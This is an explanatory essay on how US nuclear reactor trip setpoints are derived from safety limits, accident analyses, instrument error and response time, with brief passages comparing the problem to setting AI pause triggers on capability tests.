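# How nuclear reactor trip setpoints are derived, and what an AI pause trigger would need instead

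## Reactor trips, safety limits and the settings in a reactor licence

A nuclear power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction, which its operators regulate with control rods that absorb neutrons. A reactor trip, or scram, is the automatic rapid shutdown of the reactor by its protection system. Sensors measure quantities such as coolant pressure, coolant temperature, flow and neutron level. Electronics compare each signal with a setpoint, a value that engineers chose in advance, and when a signal reaches its setpoint, the system inserts the rods. In most pressurized-water reactors, the rods hang from electromagnets. When the system cuts the current, the rods fall into the core and fission power drops sharply within seconds.

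Heat production does not stop as quickly, because radioactive decay in the fuel still gives off roughly 6 or 7 percent of full power just after shutdown, and the coolant has to carry that heat away. The trip also takes time. The sensor lags slightly behind the water it measures, the electronics take a moment to respond, and the rods take a second or two to fall. The pressure or temperature may keep rising during this delay, so a system that acted only at the dangerous value would act too late.

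Instrument error is the other reason to start a trip early. If a pressure sensor reads 20 pounds per square inch too low, the trip will start when the true pressure is already that far above the setpoint, and nobody in the control room will know. The setpoint therefore has to leave a margin before the dangerous level, and most of the engineering goes into calculating that margin.

### What the rule requires

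In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors. Appendix A of each operating licence contains the plant's technical specifications (Lochbaum, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, 2013). These binding conditions set out the limits the plant must stay within, the equipment that must work and the tests that technicians must carry out. They are required by section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.36), which dates from December 1968 and has been amended many times. The text in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Technical specifications*, is current to July 9, 2026. The rule requires a plant's specifications to be derived from its safety analysis report, in which the applicant analyses what could go wrong and shows that the plant can cope.

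The rule defines a safety limit as a limit on an important process variable, needed to "reasonably protect the integrity" of certain physical barriers against an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. The main barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building. A limiting safety system setting is the setting of an automatic protective device for a variable with a significant safety function. If that variable has a safety limit, the licensee (the company that holds the licence) must choose the setting so that automatic action corrects the abnormal situation before the variable passes the limit.

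The word "before" is important, but the regulation does not specify how far ahead of the limit the action must begin, or how sure the licensee must be that an imperfect instrument will begin it in time. NRC guidance and industry standards fill that gap, and engineers and regulators have argued for decades about how to fill it properly.

The consequences of a violation also differ. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the licensee must shut it down, notify the NRC, review what happened, and record the cause and the corrective action. It may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorizes it. A limiting safety system setting is violated when the protection system does not work as required. Reaching the setpoint is not a violation, because the equipment is meant to trip the reactor at that point. If the system fails, the licensee must take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown.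 It must also notify the NRC, review the failure and record it, but the clause does not require NRC authorization for restart. This difference seems reasonable, because a reactor that has exceeded a safety limit may already have a damaged barrier, while a faulty channel weakens the reactor's protection.

The same regulation has a milder category, the limiting condition for operation, which sets the lowest level of equipment performance required for safe operation. It covers the instrument channels that start a reactor trip. It also covers periodic tests indirectly, because the rule's surveillance requirements exist to confirm that the plant still meets these conditions. If a condition is not met, the licensee must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy allowed by the technical specifications. The remedy is often to repair the equipment within a stated time.

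The rules described here are current US law, but the NRC is rewriting much of its rulebook. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, describes a "wholesale revision" of its regulations under a presidential order. The proposal's list of major provisions does not include a change to 10 CFR 50.36. Those provisions would, however, let designs depart from the General Design Criteria without a formal exemption, and Criterion 20 requires an automatic protection system. A separate proposal in September, which gHale reported in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), would revise the reporting of nonemergency events and reduce routine recordkeeping. That could change the paperwork after a failed channel but would not obviously change the logic of the settings.

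### Limits for two kinds of reactor

The NRC publishes standard technical specifications for each major reactor design, and licensees adapt them to their own plants. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) covers a common type of pressurized-water reactor, in which coolant carries heat from the core to the steam generators under enough pressure to prevent bulk boiling. NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* lists Revision 5 as the replacement for that edition, but the older text gives the full reasoning behind each limit.

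Pressure is the simpler case. The coolant system has a design pressure of 2,500 psia, meaning pounds per square inch counted from a perfect vacuum. The engineering code for pressure vessels allows a brief excursion of 10 percent above the design pressure. A different code allows 20 percent for the piping, valves and fittings, so the vessel's smaller allowance governs:

1.10 × 2,500 psia = 2,750 psia ≈ 2,735 psig

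The last figure is the safety limit. The "g" stands for gauge pressure, which is measured relative to the surrounding atmosphere and so is about 15 psi lower than absolute pressure. There is margin above the limit, because the builders test the components with water at 125 percent of design pressure before first operation, with no fuel in the core. Still, according to the NRC text, exceeding the limit may cause the coolant system to fail immediately.

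If the pressure exceeds the limit while the reactor is running, the licensee has one hour to bring the pressure back within the limit and put the reactor in hot standby, a state in which the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot. If the reactor was already shut down, the licensee has five minutes to bring the pressure back within the limit. The time is shorter because a shut-down vessel may be colder, and cold steel is less ductile, so the same pressure is more likely to crack it. The specification does not require operators to cool the plant further in that case, because cooling would add thermal stress to a vessel that is already under too much pressure.

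The second safety limit concerns the fuel. In normal conditions, small bubbles form on the hot cladding and break away. This process, called nucleate boiling, moves heat into the water very efficiently and keeps the cladding only slightly hotter than the boiling point. If the heat flow becomes too great for the local pressure, temperature and coolant flow, the bubbles merge into a film of steam that insulates the metal. This is the boiling crisis, or departure from nucleate boiling. Heat transfer drops sharply, the cladding temperature rises rapidly, and the zirconium in the cladding starts to react with water to form a weaker oxide. The weakened cladding may break and release radioactive material into the coolant.

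Engineers have to calculate the distance to that crisis because no sensor measures it directly. They divide the heat flow at which the crisis would begin by the actual heat flow at the same spot, so the crisis begins when this ratio falls to 1. The design requirement in the Westinghouse text is a probability of at least 95 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level, that the hottest fuel rod does not reach the crisis. A second requirement keeps the centre of the fuel pellets from melting, since a melting pellet expands and can burst its cladding from inside. Operators are given these requirements as a set of curves showing which combinations of power, pressure and average coolant temperature are acceptable.

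A boiling-water reactor lets the coolant boil in the core and sends the steam straight to the turbine. It runs at a much lower pressure, around 1,000 psig, and the usual safety limit for the General Electric designs is 1,325 psig in the steam space at the top of the vessel. An NRC training manual uses the same number to show how a limit gets into a licence. If the safety analysis uses 1,325 psig as the maximum coolant pressure, the technical specifications will impose that limit. The fuel limit is instead set on the critical power ratio, which is the power at which a fuel assembly would enter the boiling crisis divided by the power it is actually producing. The safety limit for this ratio is somewhat above 1 and depends on the fuel and the plant.

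Boiling-water reactors also have a safety limit that sets a minimum rather than a maximum. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, Safety Limit 2.1.1.3 requires the water in the vessel to stay above the top of the active fuel, according to an NRC letter on licence amendments.

### From the safety limit down to normal operation

For a variable that becomes dangerous as it rises, such as pressure, the values that engineers work with form a ladder. This is the order from the top down:

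| Value | What it is |
|---|---|
| Safety limit | The limit in the licence that protects a barrier |
| Analytical limit | The value at which the accident analysis assumes that protective action starts |
| Limiting trip setpoint | The analytical limit minus an allowance for instrument error |
| Nominal trip setpoint | The value that technicians actually set, at or below the limiting trip setpoint |
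| Normal operation | The usual operating range, with room above it for expected swings |

For a variable that becomes dangerous as it falls, like the water level at Peach Bottom, the ladder turns upside down.

The analytical limit is set below the safety limit because the variable can keep rising after protective action begins. Engineers find the analytical limit by simulating accidents. The limiting trip setpoint is below the analytical limit by the channel uncertainty, which is the total allowance for error in the instrument channel, the whole chain from sensor to trip signal. A licensee may choose to add extra margin below that. Many licences also contain an allowable value. If a test finds the setpoint beyond this value, the licensee must treat the channel as faulty.

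According to NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft guide issued for comment, no terminology is universally accepted, and plants' terms differ from one another and from the industry standard. The draft uses "limiting setpoint" for the limiting trip setpoint and "total loop uncertainty" for the channel uncertainty.

The legal requirement to act "before" a safety limit applies to variables that have a safety limit of their own, but many trips act on variables that have none. Coolant flow, for example, has no safety limit but matters because low flow brings the boiling crisis closer. In the draft, the NRC staff therefore treated every analytical limit as a surrogate safety limit, under the same requirements as a real one. They did so because the safety analysis shows that the plant stays within its safety limits only on the condition that certain actions start by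 certain values. If an action starts later, the plant might still stay within those limits, but the analysis no longer shows that it will.

Engineers also avoid putting the setpoint too close to normal operation, because ordinary swings in pressure or power would then shut down a healthy reactor. Each needless trip takes the plant off the grid and puts its equipment through an abrupt change in operating conditions.

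### Setpoint and trippoint

The 2014 draft makes a distinction that everyday talk about thresholds tends to blur. The setpoint is the value at which a channel trips in a test, or at which engineers intend it to trip in service. The trippoint is the true value of the process variable at the moment when the channel actually trips in service. The draft connects the two in one line:

trippoint = measured setpoint + unknown error

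The setpoint is a fixed number, but the trippoint is a random variable, which can take a range of values, some more likely than others. Nobody can know the trippoint's value in advance.

Suppose, for illustration, that the analytical limit for high pressure is 2,420 psig and the channel uncertainty is 30 psi. The limiting trip setpoint is then 2,390 psig, and the technicians allow another 10 psi of margin by setting the channel to 2,380 psig. When the pressure rises months later, the sensor has drifted since its last calibration, the room is warmer than it was during the test, and the test gauge was slightly off. If these errors make the channel read 25 psi low, it trips at a true pressure of 2,405 psig, which is below the analytical limit. If they make it read 45 psi low, it trips at 2,425 psig, which is higher than the safety analysis assumed but still far below the safety limit of 2,735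 psig.

Let *S* be the setpoint, *E* the error and *A* the analytical limit. The channel acts in time when *S* + *E* ≤ *A*. No choice of *S* can guarantee this if *E* has no firm upper bound. Engineers therefore study how *E* behaves and choose *S* so that the inequality holds with high probability. This makes the regulation's "before" a claim about the statistics of instrument error, and it is only as reliable as those statistics.

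The NRC staff held to this view strictly. The 2006 industry standard used the term "actual trip setpoint" for a value that becomes known at the time of measurement. The draft guide has no equivalent term because the measurement also contains error, so the exact trip point remains unknown even during the test. Digital equipment does not remove this uncertainty, because the setpoint in a digital channel is a stored number that does not drift, but the sensor readings it is compared with still contain error.

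The draft never became official guidance. The final revision, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), came from a different draft and endorses a 2018 industry standard. But the unadopted draft records that too little allowance for drift and changing conditions led to operational problems, and that some setpoints may have let plants run outside the values their technical specifications permitted. When licensees later set up formal programmes to check, they found that the setpoints in their calibration procedures conflicted with their engineering calculations.

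### The same question for AI

An AI pause trigger is a measured condition, agreed in advance, that would halt or slow the development of AI systems. The condition would be a result on a test of some capability, such as carrying out long research tasks or breaking into computers. Much as with a reactor's setpoint and trippoint, the capability a model really has when the trigger fires is the threshold plus an unknown error. Engineers can study that error in a pressure channel because they can check the sensor against a reference instrument and keep records over years. AI capability has no agreed error model, meaning an accepted account of how far a test result can be from what the model can really do, and how often. Without one, nobody can work out how much margin a threshold leaves, and fast progress makes a thin margin more dangerous because capability keeps rising while people decide what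 to do. The nuclear method is worth examining because it splits one number into a limit, an allowance for delay and an allowance for each known source of error, so one can ask which of these anyone could estimate for an AI system today.

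## Analytical limits and the accident analyses behind them

The setpoint calculation starts from the analytical limit, so if that limit is wrong, the setpoint will be wrong too, however good the instruments are. Arnholt's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2011) describes the method for a small reactor design called mPower and notes that analytical limits normally leave out instrument accuracy. The accident analysis must first determine how far the true pressure or power can rise before the trip starts without the plant going on to exceed its safety limits. An AI pause trigger would need a limit of the same kind before anyone could say how much measurement error it can tolerate.

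### Testing a trial value

Nobody drives a power reactor towards fuel damage to see where the damage begins. The limits come from computer analyses of a wide but finite range of operating conditions, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Race to Resolve the Boiling Water Reactor Safety Limit Problem* explains. The analysts usually proceed like this:

1. Choose a design-basis event, meaning a fault that the plant must be able to withstand.
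2. Set the starting conditions and the physics parameters to the unfavourable ends of their ranges.
3. Assume that one component needed to deal with the event fails. Assume as well that the most effective control rod sticks outside the core when the others fall.
4. Assume that the trip starts when the measured variable reaches a trial value, and include the longest expected delays.
5. Simulate the event and find the worst value of each quantity that has a limit.
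6. Compare that value with the limit. If it is over, choose an earlier trial value and run the simulation again.

In an example with invented numbers, a high-pressure trip must keep the pressure below a safety limit of 2,735 psig. The analysts first assume a trip at 2,500 psig, but the simulated pressure peaks at 2,750 psig, above the safety limit. When they lower the assumed trip to 2,420 psig, the peak falls to 2,680 psig, so 2,420 psig can serve as the analytical limit for that event. One trip usually protects against several events, so the analysts repeat the exercise for each and use the analytical limit set by the most demanding one.

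The acceptance criteria for an event depend on how often analysts expect it to happen. The *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which contains the public safety analysis for a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor, classes the accidental withdrawal of a group of control rods as a fault of moderate frequency, so it must not damage the fuel. In a rod ejection, the housing around a rod mechanism breaks and the rod shoots out of the core. This is so unlikely that analysts accept some fuel damage, provided, among other conditions, that the fuel at the hottest spot holds less than 200 calories per gram. The worst of the four ejection cases reached 181 calories per gram.

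### A control-rod withdrawal, step by step

If a fault in the control system pulls control rods out of the core, the power rises. The AP1000 analysis of this fault starts with the reactor hot and the chain reaction just able to sustain itself, but at only a billionth of full power, because a low starting power gives the highest peak in heat flow. The analysis then assumes that reactivity, a measure of how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow, increases faster than it would if the two most effective groups of rods were withdrawn together at top speed.

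As uranium fuel heats up, it captures more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction and limits the rise in power. The strength of this Doppler feedback largely determines how high the power goes, so the analysts use a deliberately low value for it. They also assume that the coolant pressure is 50 psi below normal, which brings the boiling crisis closer, and that the most effective control rod is stuck outside the core. The trip needs signals from only two of four channels, so it still works if one fails. The analysts found no single equipment failure that made the outcome worse.

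Several trips could stop this event, including some that respond to much lower neutron levels. The analysis relies on a later one, which has a nominal setpoint of 25 percent of full power. The analysts add 10 percentage points for instrument and setpoint errors, so they assume the trip starts at 35 percent.

The simulated power passes 35 percent after 10.4 seconds and peaks at 10.6 seconds, but the control rods do not begin to fall until 11.3 seconds, so Doppler feedback stops the first surge before the trip has any effect. Without the trip, the control rods would keep moving out and the power could climb again. Heat takes time to travel from the fuel into the water, so the heat flow at the surface of the fuel rods peaks later, at 12.7 seconds, and at much less than its normal full-power value. The ratio that measures the margin to the boiling crisis stays above its design limit throughout.

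The power rises so quickly that an error in the setpoint has a negligible effect on when the rods are released, so a trial value somewhat above 35 percent would have changed the result very little. The analysts added an allowance to the setpoint they wanted and checked that the sum, 35 percent, was safe. They did not look for the highest value that would pass, so the analysis does not establish how much higher a safe value could be.

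The least favourable value in a range can be hard to predict, as a second reactor shows. NuScale's *Response to SDAA Audit Question* (2024) includes a draft analysis of the same fault for the US460, a small modular reactor. NRC guidance treats the lowest starting power as the worst case, which was true of the AP1000. But the US460 has a separate trip on the rate of power increase, which stops the event early when the power is very low. The analysts tried starting powers from 1 watt to 15 percent of full power and a wide range of withdrawal speeds. In the worst case, the reactor started at 500 kilowatts and the rods added reactivity at about one-fiftieth of the fastest rate examined, which was slow enough to avoid the rate trip at first and give the coolant time to heat up.

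| | AP1000 | US460 |
|---|---|---|
| Trip value assumed in the analysis | 35% of full power | 25% of full power |
| Power reaches that value | 10.4 s | 201 s |
| Trip | Rods begin to fall at 11.3 s | Trip actuated at 203 s |
| Power peaks | 10.6 s | 205 s |

The 25 percent in the US460 column is an analytical limit, while the AP1000's is a nominal setpoint, so the two numbers are not comparable. In the US460 case, the hottest fuel reaches 1,007 °F, far below the limit of 4,791 °F. The ratio that measures the distance to the boiling crisis never falls below 10.0, and anything above 1.435 is acceptable.

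### Protecting a quantity that no sensor measures

Both analyses limit fuel temperature, which operators of today's pressurized-water reactors cannot measure. The protection system has to act on surrogate variables, which are measurable quantities that stand in for fuel temperature. NRC's *DG-1363 Nonconcurrence Support Documents* argue that analytical limits deserve so much care because the limits on these variables take the place of the fuel temperature limit, so a mistake in them weakens the protection of the core. The documents include draft replies to industry comments on the 2014 draft guide. An NRC staff member wrote the replies in about 2015, and the agency later released them without having issued or endorsed them.

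Two of the AP1000's trips show how this works. Both use the difference in temperature (ΔT) between the water leaving the reactor and the water entering it, which increases with power. The overpower ΔT trip limits the heat produced per foot of fuel rod, which largely determines how hot the centre of the fuel gets. The overtemperature ΔT trip protects against the boiling crisis. Because the crisis depends on several things, the system continuously adjusts this trip's setpoint for coolant temperature, coolant pressure and the balance of power between the top and bottom of the core.

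A surrogate is reliable only under certain conditions. ΔT tracks power as long as the water leaving the core is not boiling. Boiling water absorbs heat without getting hotter, so power could rise with little change in ΔT. The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse plants therefore require a demonstration that the water leaving the core stays, on average, at or below the point where bulk boiling begins. Neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel can read low after a sudden cooling, because the neutrons they count must first pass through a layer of water, and colder, denser water stops more of them.

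The speed of a rod withdrawal affects which trip stops it. The AP1000 analysts simulated withdrawals from full power at many different rates, assuming a high-power trip at 118 percent. In a fast case, the neutron level reached the trip value after 6.6 seconds, before the coolant had warmed much. In a case 25 times slower, the power rose slowly enough for the coolant to heat up with it, and the overtemperature ΔT trip acted only after 508 seconds. The slow withdrawals came closer to the boiling crisis because the heat flowing into the water had time to keep up with the power. Both trips are needed to cover the whole range of rates.

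The choice of surrogate can be disputed even in a calculation. In its startup analysis, NuScale first judged the risk of fuel melting by the heat produced per foot of rod, which peaked at 6.0 kilowatts against a limit of 14.2. NRC reviewers wanted support for applying that limit, which was worked out for steady operation, to this kind of event. NuScale then revised the analysis to calculate the fuel temperature itself. The reactor passes either way, but the revised analysis no longer depends on the steady-operation limit.

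### Stacked assumptions and best estimates

The AP1000 startup case is a conservative analysis, in which analysts set most of the important inputs to unfavorable values and show that the plant remains safe. This way, they don't need to know how likely each unfavorable value is. NRC reviewers took the same approach under an older review plan, looking at the extremes of the allowed reactor conditions and at control rod withdrawals up to the maximum rates.

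When analysts set every input pessimistically, nobody can tell how conservative the final answer is. Suppose that five inputs vary independently, and that analysts set each one to a value the real plant would exceed only 5 percent of the time. The chance that all five are that bad at once is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million, so the analysis describes a plant that almost certainly does not exist. That figure is not the chance of exceeding the safety limit, because many other combinations could also give a high peak. Pushing an input to its extreme can also make the event milder, as the US460 case shows.

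The alternative is best-estimate analysis plus uncertainty. Analysts use their most realistic model and describe each uncertain input with a probability distribution. They draw a random value for each of these inputs, run the simulation, record the peak, and repeat with new values. The peaks form a distribution, and the analysts can find a value that covers, say, 95 percent of it.

Simulations of reactor accidents can be slow, so the number of runs matters. The usual answer comes from a result published by the American statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. Let *q* be the peak temperature that 95 percent of all possible runs would stay below. The analysts do not know *q*, but they can work out how many runs they need to be fairly sure that their highest result is at least as high as *q*:

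- One random run stays below *q* with probability 0.95.
- All *n* independent runs stay below *q* with probability 0.95ⁿ.
- At least one run reaches or passes *q* with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For 95 percent confidence, the last probability must be at least 0.95:

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The smallest number of runs that works is 59, which gives 95.2 percent confidence, while 58 runs give 94.9 percent. To test a trial trip value, the analysts would run the event 59 times with that value and compare the highest peak with the limit. If the highest peak is within the limit, they can say with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of possible outcomes are also within it.

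The number 59 does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on how many inputs are uncertain. Ten uncertain inputs need no more runs than two, which is why the method became popular. The answer is rough, though. The highest of 59 results lies on average at about the 98th percentile, and another set of 59 runs could give a noticeably different maximum. The second-highest result varies less, but using it requires 93 runs. In either case, analysts have to fix the number of runs in advance and keep every result. If they can discard an unfavorable result, or start again after a failure, the 95 percent confidence no longer holds.

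If the model is fast enough, analysts can run it many more times. Sermer, Weaver and colleagues (2008), in *Using Statistical Inference for Decision Making in Best Estimate Analyses*, recommend at least 10,000 simulations for a reasonable estimate of the error distribution, and mention methods like Wilks's as an option when that would take too long. Their main concern is which distribution to use. For the overpower trip of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, let *y* be the true power at which the fuel would dry out (the boiling crisis), and let *Y* be the computed value. The error is ε = *Y* − *y*. If 95 percent of errors are no larger than *u*, a trip set at *Y* − *u* has a 95 percent probability of being at or below the true dryout power. For example, if the computed dryout power is 125 percent and *u* is 7 points, the trip is set at 118 percent.

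According to Sermer and colleagues, many analysts ignore the error. They vary the inputs around their best estimate and read a percentile directly from the outputs, which gives the right answer only if the errors are symmetric about zero. The errors are often asymmetric. For example, a calculation that picks the highest of several hundred fuel channels tends to pick one whose computed value is too high, so the maximum is biased upwards. Their own method, like Wilks's, still assumes that the model represents the physics well. If the model leaves out a physical effect, running it 10,000 times instead of 59 will not reveal it.

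In practice, analysts mix the two approaches. For control-rod withdrawals at power, the AP1000 analysts used nominal starting conditions and included the uncertainty in those conditions in the limit on the boiling-crisis ratio, but they still assumed a stuck rod and the longest delays. NuScale asked the NRC in December 2021 to approve a statistical method for setting its limit on heat flow, according to the NRC's evaluation.

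### Whether spare margin may be spent

If the accident analysis is more pessimistic than it needs to be, a plant might reasonably want to move the setpoint closer to the analytical limit, which leaves more room above normal operation and causes fewer needless trips. Industry commenters argued to the NRC in 2014, as the NRC staff author paraphrased it, that safety analyses already contain conservatisms, and that these reduce the margin needed between the analytical limit and the setpoint.

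The commenters were surely right that the slack exists, and some of it has been quantified. The AP1000's full-power rod ejection cases start from 102 percent power to allow for error in the power measurement, although the plant's flow measurement supports an allowance of 1 percent. Westinghouse also compared the calculated strength of the ejected rods with startup tests and found that the calculations were consistently too high.

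The staff author also accepted that a plant can exceed an analytical limit without exceeding the safety limit behind it. The author added that if a safety analysis states an analytical limit of *x* but the simulation used 1.05*x*, it may be appropriate to work down from 1.05*x* to the setpoint. Other conservatisms might count, but the licensee would first have to quantify them and show that the new value is consistent with the analysis.

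The author's other objection was that plant behaviour beyond the analysed limits is "not necessarily linear". For example, a little more power makes the cladding a little hotter up to the boiling crisis, but beyond it the temperature jumps. Extending the first part of that curve in a straight line would badly underestimate the danger. The plant may also enter conditions that nobody has simulated. In March 2005 General Electric reported such a case for boiling-water reactors. If a pressure regulator fails open, the vessel pressure can drop below 785 psig while the power is still above 25 percent, and the analyses behind the fuel limit had not covered that combination. Such a state may be harmless, but someone has to analyse it to find out.

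The staff author has the stronger argument, mainly because industry can meet the demand. A licensee who believes that a trip at 120 percent is as safe as one at 118 can rerun the accident analysis at 120. If the plant passes, 120 becomes the new analytical limit and the instrument allowance stays the same. Shrinking the instrument allowance instead, on the grounds that the accident analysis is probably conservative, mixes two separate calculations and makes it easy to use the same margin twice. For instance, licensees have used better flow measurement to justify small increases in licensed power, and margin used that way is no longer available for a setpoint.

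Commenters disliked the term "surrogate safety limit" for an analytical limit, and the author agreed to remove it because it had more to do with the content of licences than with computing the numbers.

Canadian engineers have had a similar dispute under more pressure, because as the heat transport systems of CANDU reactors age, the plants may have to reduce power to stay far enough below the overpower trip. Some in the industry therefore wanted to raise the setpoints by changing the statistical method. Laratta (2013), in *Variable ROP Setpoints Remove Random Epistemic Detector Error*, complained that supporters of the change had not disclosed how they ruled out excess conservatism in the existing design, and that defenders of the old method had not justified it either. Laratta proposed letting the setpoints vary with live detector readings. The current calculation uses simulated readings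 and adds an allowance for their error, which Laratta argued would be unnecessary with live readings.

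## Response time and rate of change

When analysts test a trial trip value, they also have to assume how long the trip will take. A quick trip at 2,420 psig may protect the plant better than a slow one at 2,400 psig. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* defines the total delay to trip as the time from when the plant reaches the trip conditions to when the rods are free and begin to fall. The rods then take a few more seconds to travel into the core.

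### From the crossing to the rods

A trip goes through these stages:

1. The sensor responds to the change. A pressure transmitter usually sits at the end of a narrow pipe called a sensing line, which adds a little delay of its own.
2. The channel's electronics filter the signal and compare it with the setpoint.
3. Logic circuits count how many channels have reached their setpoints.
4. The trip breakers open and cut the current to the rod mechanisms, which let go of the rods once their magnetic fields have died away.
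5. The rods fall under gravity.

The AP1000 analysts assumed these delays for the first four stages together:

| Trip | Value assumed in the analysis | Delay until the rods begin to fall |
|---|---|---|
| High neutron level (high setting) | 118% of full power | 0.9 s |
| High coolant pressure | 2,460 psia | 2.0 s |
| Overtemperature ΔT | Varies with plant conditions | 2.0 s |
| Low coolant flow | 87% of loop flow | 1.45 s |
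| Low coolant pump speed | 90% | 0.767 s |

The rods take another 2.47 seconds to reach the dashpot, a buffer that slows them over roughly the last 15 percent of their travel. A high-pressure trip therefore takes about 4.5 seconds from the crossing until the rods are most of the way in. When all the coolant pumps are slowing down, the analysts use 2.09 seconds for the fall because less water pushes up against the rods.

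The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, for a larger pressurized-water design, gives similar numbers. Its delays range from 0.7 seconds for trips on the neutron signal to 1.9 seconds for trips on water level, and it allows 3.5 seconds for the rods to fall all the way. In most events, the fall time barely affects the results as long as the rods go in. It matters more for loss of coolant flow and rod ejection, because the fuel comes closest to damage within the first few seconds.

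Every trip in a plant uses the same breakers and rods, so the difference between 0.7 and 1.9 seconds must come mostly from the sensors and the signal processing. The electronics can respond within milliseconds. *Test study on the RPS of TMSR-SF1 reactor* (2015) reports that, in repeated tests, a molten-salt reactor's protection system took an average of 3.86 milliseconds to respond to analogue inputs and 0.41 milliseconds to respond to digital ones. Temperature sensors are much slower because heat has to pass through their metal casing. Wu, Hsu and Chow (1979), in *The Determination of Time Constants of Reactor Pressure and Temperature Sensors*, estimated a time constant of 8.4 seconds for one temperature sensor.

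### Overshoot and sensor lag

If a variable rises at a steady rate *r* and the protection system takes a time *d* to act, the variable will pass the trip value by roughly

overshoot ≈ *r* × *d*

Suppose the coolant pressure is rising by 20 psi per second and the total delay is 2 seconds. The pressure will be 20 × 2 = 40 psi above the trip value when the rods begin to fall. With the AP1000's assumed trip at 2,460 psia, the pressure would then be 2,500 psia, and it may keep rising after that.

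Part of the delay is sensor lag, which works a little differently from a fixed wait. Engineers often describe a sensor as a first-order system, meaning that its reading *y* moves towards the true value *x* at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

τ × d*y*/d*t* = *x* − *y*

The time constant τ (tau) measures how sluggish the sensor is. After a sudden jump in the true value, the reading covers about 63 percent of the distance in one time constant and 95 percent in three. If the true value instead climbs steadily at rate *r*, the reading starts to fall behind, and after a few time constants it climbs at the same rate but stays low by

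lag error = *r* × τ

On a long, steady ramp, the sensor's lag acts like a plain delay of τ seconds, because a reading that is low by *r*τ reaches the setpoint τ seconds late. If the sensor in the example has a time constant of 0.5 seconds, it reads 10 psi low. The other 1.5 seconds of delay add 30 psi, for the same total of 40 psi. Adding the 10 psi to the 40 would count the sensor's lag twice.

The straight-line estimate fails for neutron power, which can grow exponentially. If power doubles every *D* seconds, it multiplies by 2^(*d*/*D*) during a delay of *d* seconds. During a 0.7-second delay, power grows by 5 percent if the doubling time is 10 seconds, but it would grow 128-fold if the doubling time were 0.1 seconds and nothing else slowed it. This is why Doppler feedback, rather than the rods, had to stop the first surge in the AP1000 startup case. Delay in an AI pause trigger would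 also matter more if capability were growing exponentially.

### Where the allowance belongs

The analysts who found the analytical limit included the delay in their simulation, so the limit is already low enough to leave room for the 40 psi overshoot. Subtracting the 40 psi from the setpoint as well would usually be a mistake.

In the earlier hypothetical high-pressure trip, the limiting trip setpoint was 2,390 psig. Subtracting another 40 psi for response time would lower it to 2,350 psig, which is safe but makes needless trips more likely.

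Several industry commenters on the 2014 draft guide worried that it would require this second subtraction. According to draft replies that the NRC later released, it did not. Their author wrote that delays have to be "accounted for somewhere", usually in the analytical limit, and that engineers must also allow for delays that a particular instrument installation can introduce and that the safety analysis left out.

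GPU Nuclear's *Instrument Error Calculation and Setpoint Determination*, an engineering standard used at Three Mile Island Unit 1, requires an allowance for overshoot and for the response time of the whole channel, including the sensor, unless the engineers who set the process limit have already accounted for both. This rule only works if the people calculating the setpoint know what the accident analysts assumed.

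New equipment can add delay long after the original analysis. In laboratory tests described in the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Reports within the area of nuclear power plant instrumentation*, a digital transmitter lagged an analogue one by up to 200 milliseconds. A digital unit that converts differential pressure into a level signal took 250 milliseconds, compared with 50 for the old analogue unit.

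An extra 200 milliseconds matters only if it makes the total delay longer than the analysts assumed. If they assumed 2.0 seconds and the slower channel takes 1.6, the analysis still covers it and the setpoint can stay the same. If the old channel already took the full 2.0 seconds, the pressure in the example will overshoot by a further 20 × 0.2 = 4 psi with the new one. The engineers can add 4 psi to the channel uncertainty, which lowers the limiting trip setpoint to 2,386 psig, or the analysts can rerun the accident with a delay of 2.2 seconds. The 4 psi is a bias, because a late signal always errs in the same direction when pressure is rising. It also depends on the assumed rate, so the engineers have to use the fastest rise in any event that relies on the trip.

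### Trips that respond to speed

A trip based on a variable's level acts later than it needs to when the variable starts far from its setpoint and is changing quickly. A reactor starting up at a billionth of full power must double its power about 28 times before it reaches 25 percent. With a doubling time of 10 seconds, that takes more than four and a half minutes. A trip based on the doubling time itself can act as soon as the detectors have a usable signal, while the power is still very low.

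The U.S. EPR has such a trip, set at a doubling time of 20 seconds. Its uncertainty is 10 seconds, so the accident analysts assume it acts only when the doubling time has fallen to 10 seconds. This allowance is half the setpoint, while the allowance on the same plant's high-pressure trip is 25 psi in normal conditions, about 1 percent of its setpoint.

Rates are hard to measure because subtracting two readings removes most of the signal and keeps the noise. Suppose each power reading has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent of full power. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7 percent. If the readings are one second apart, the error in the rate is 0.7 percent per second. If they are a tenth of a second apart, it is 7 percent per second, which could trip a reactor running at steady power. Spacing the readings further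 apart reduces the noise but slows the measurement, so the rate trip saves less time.

Filtering involves the same compromise, because it prevents false alarms over power spikes too short to heat the fuel but makes the channel slower. According to *A stochastic model of a nuclear reactor with directed percolation* (2026), power channels in VVERs, the Russian family of pressurized-water reactors, typically have a filtering time constant τ of 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. In the paper's model, the filter divides the variance of the power fluctuations by 1 + ωτ, where ω is the rate at which a fluctuation dies away. If ω is 10 per second and τ is 0.5 seconds, the variance falls by a factor of 6.

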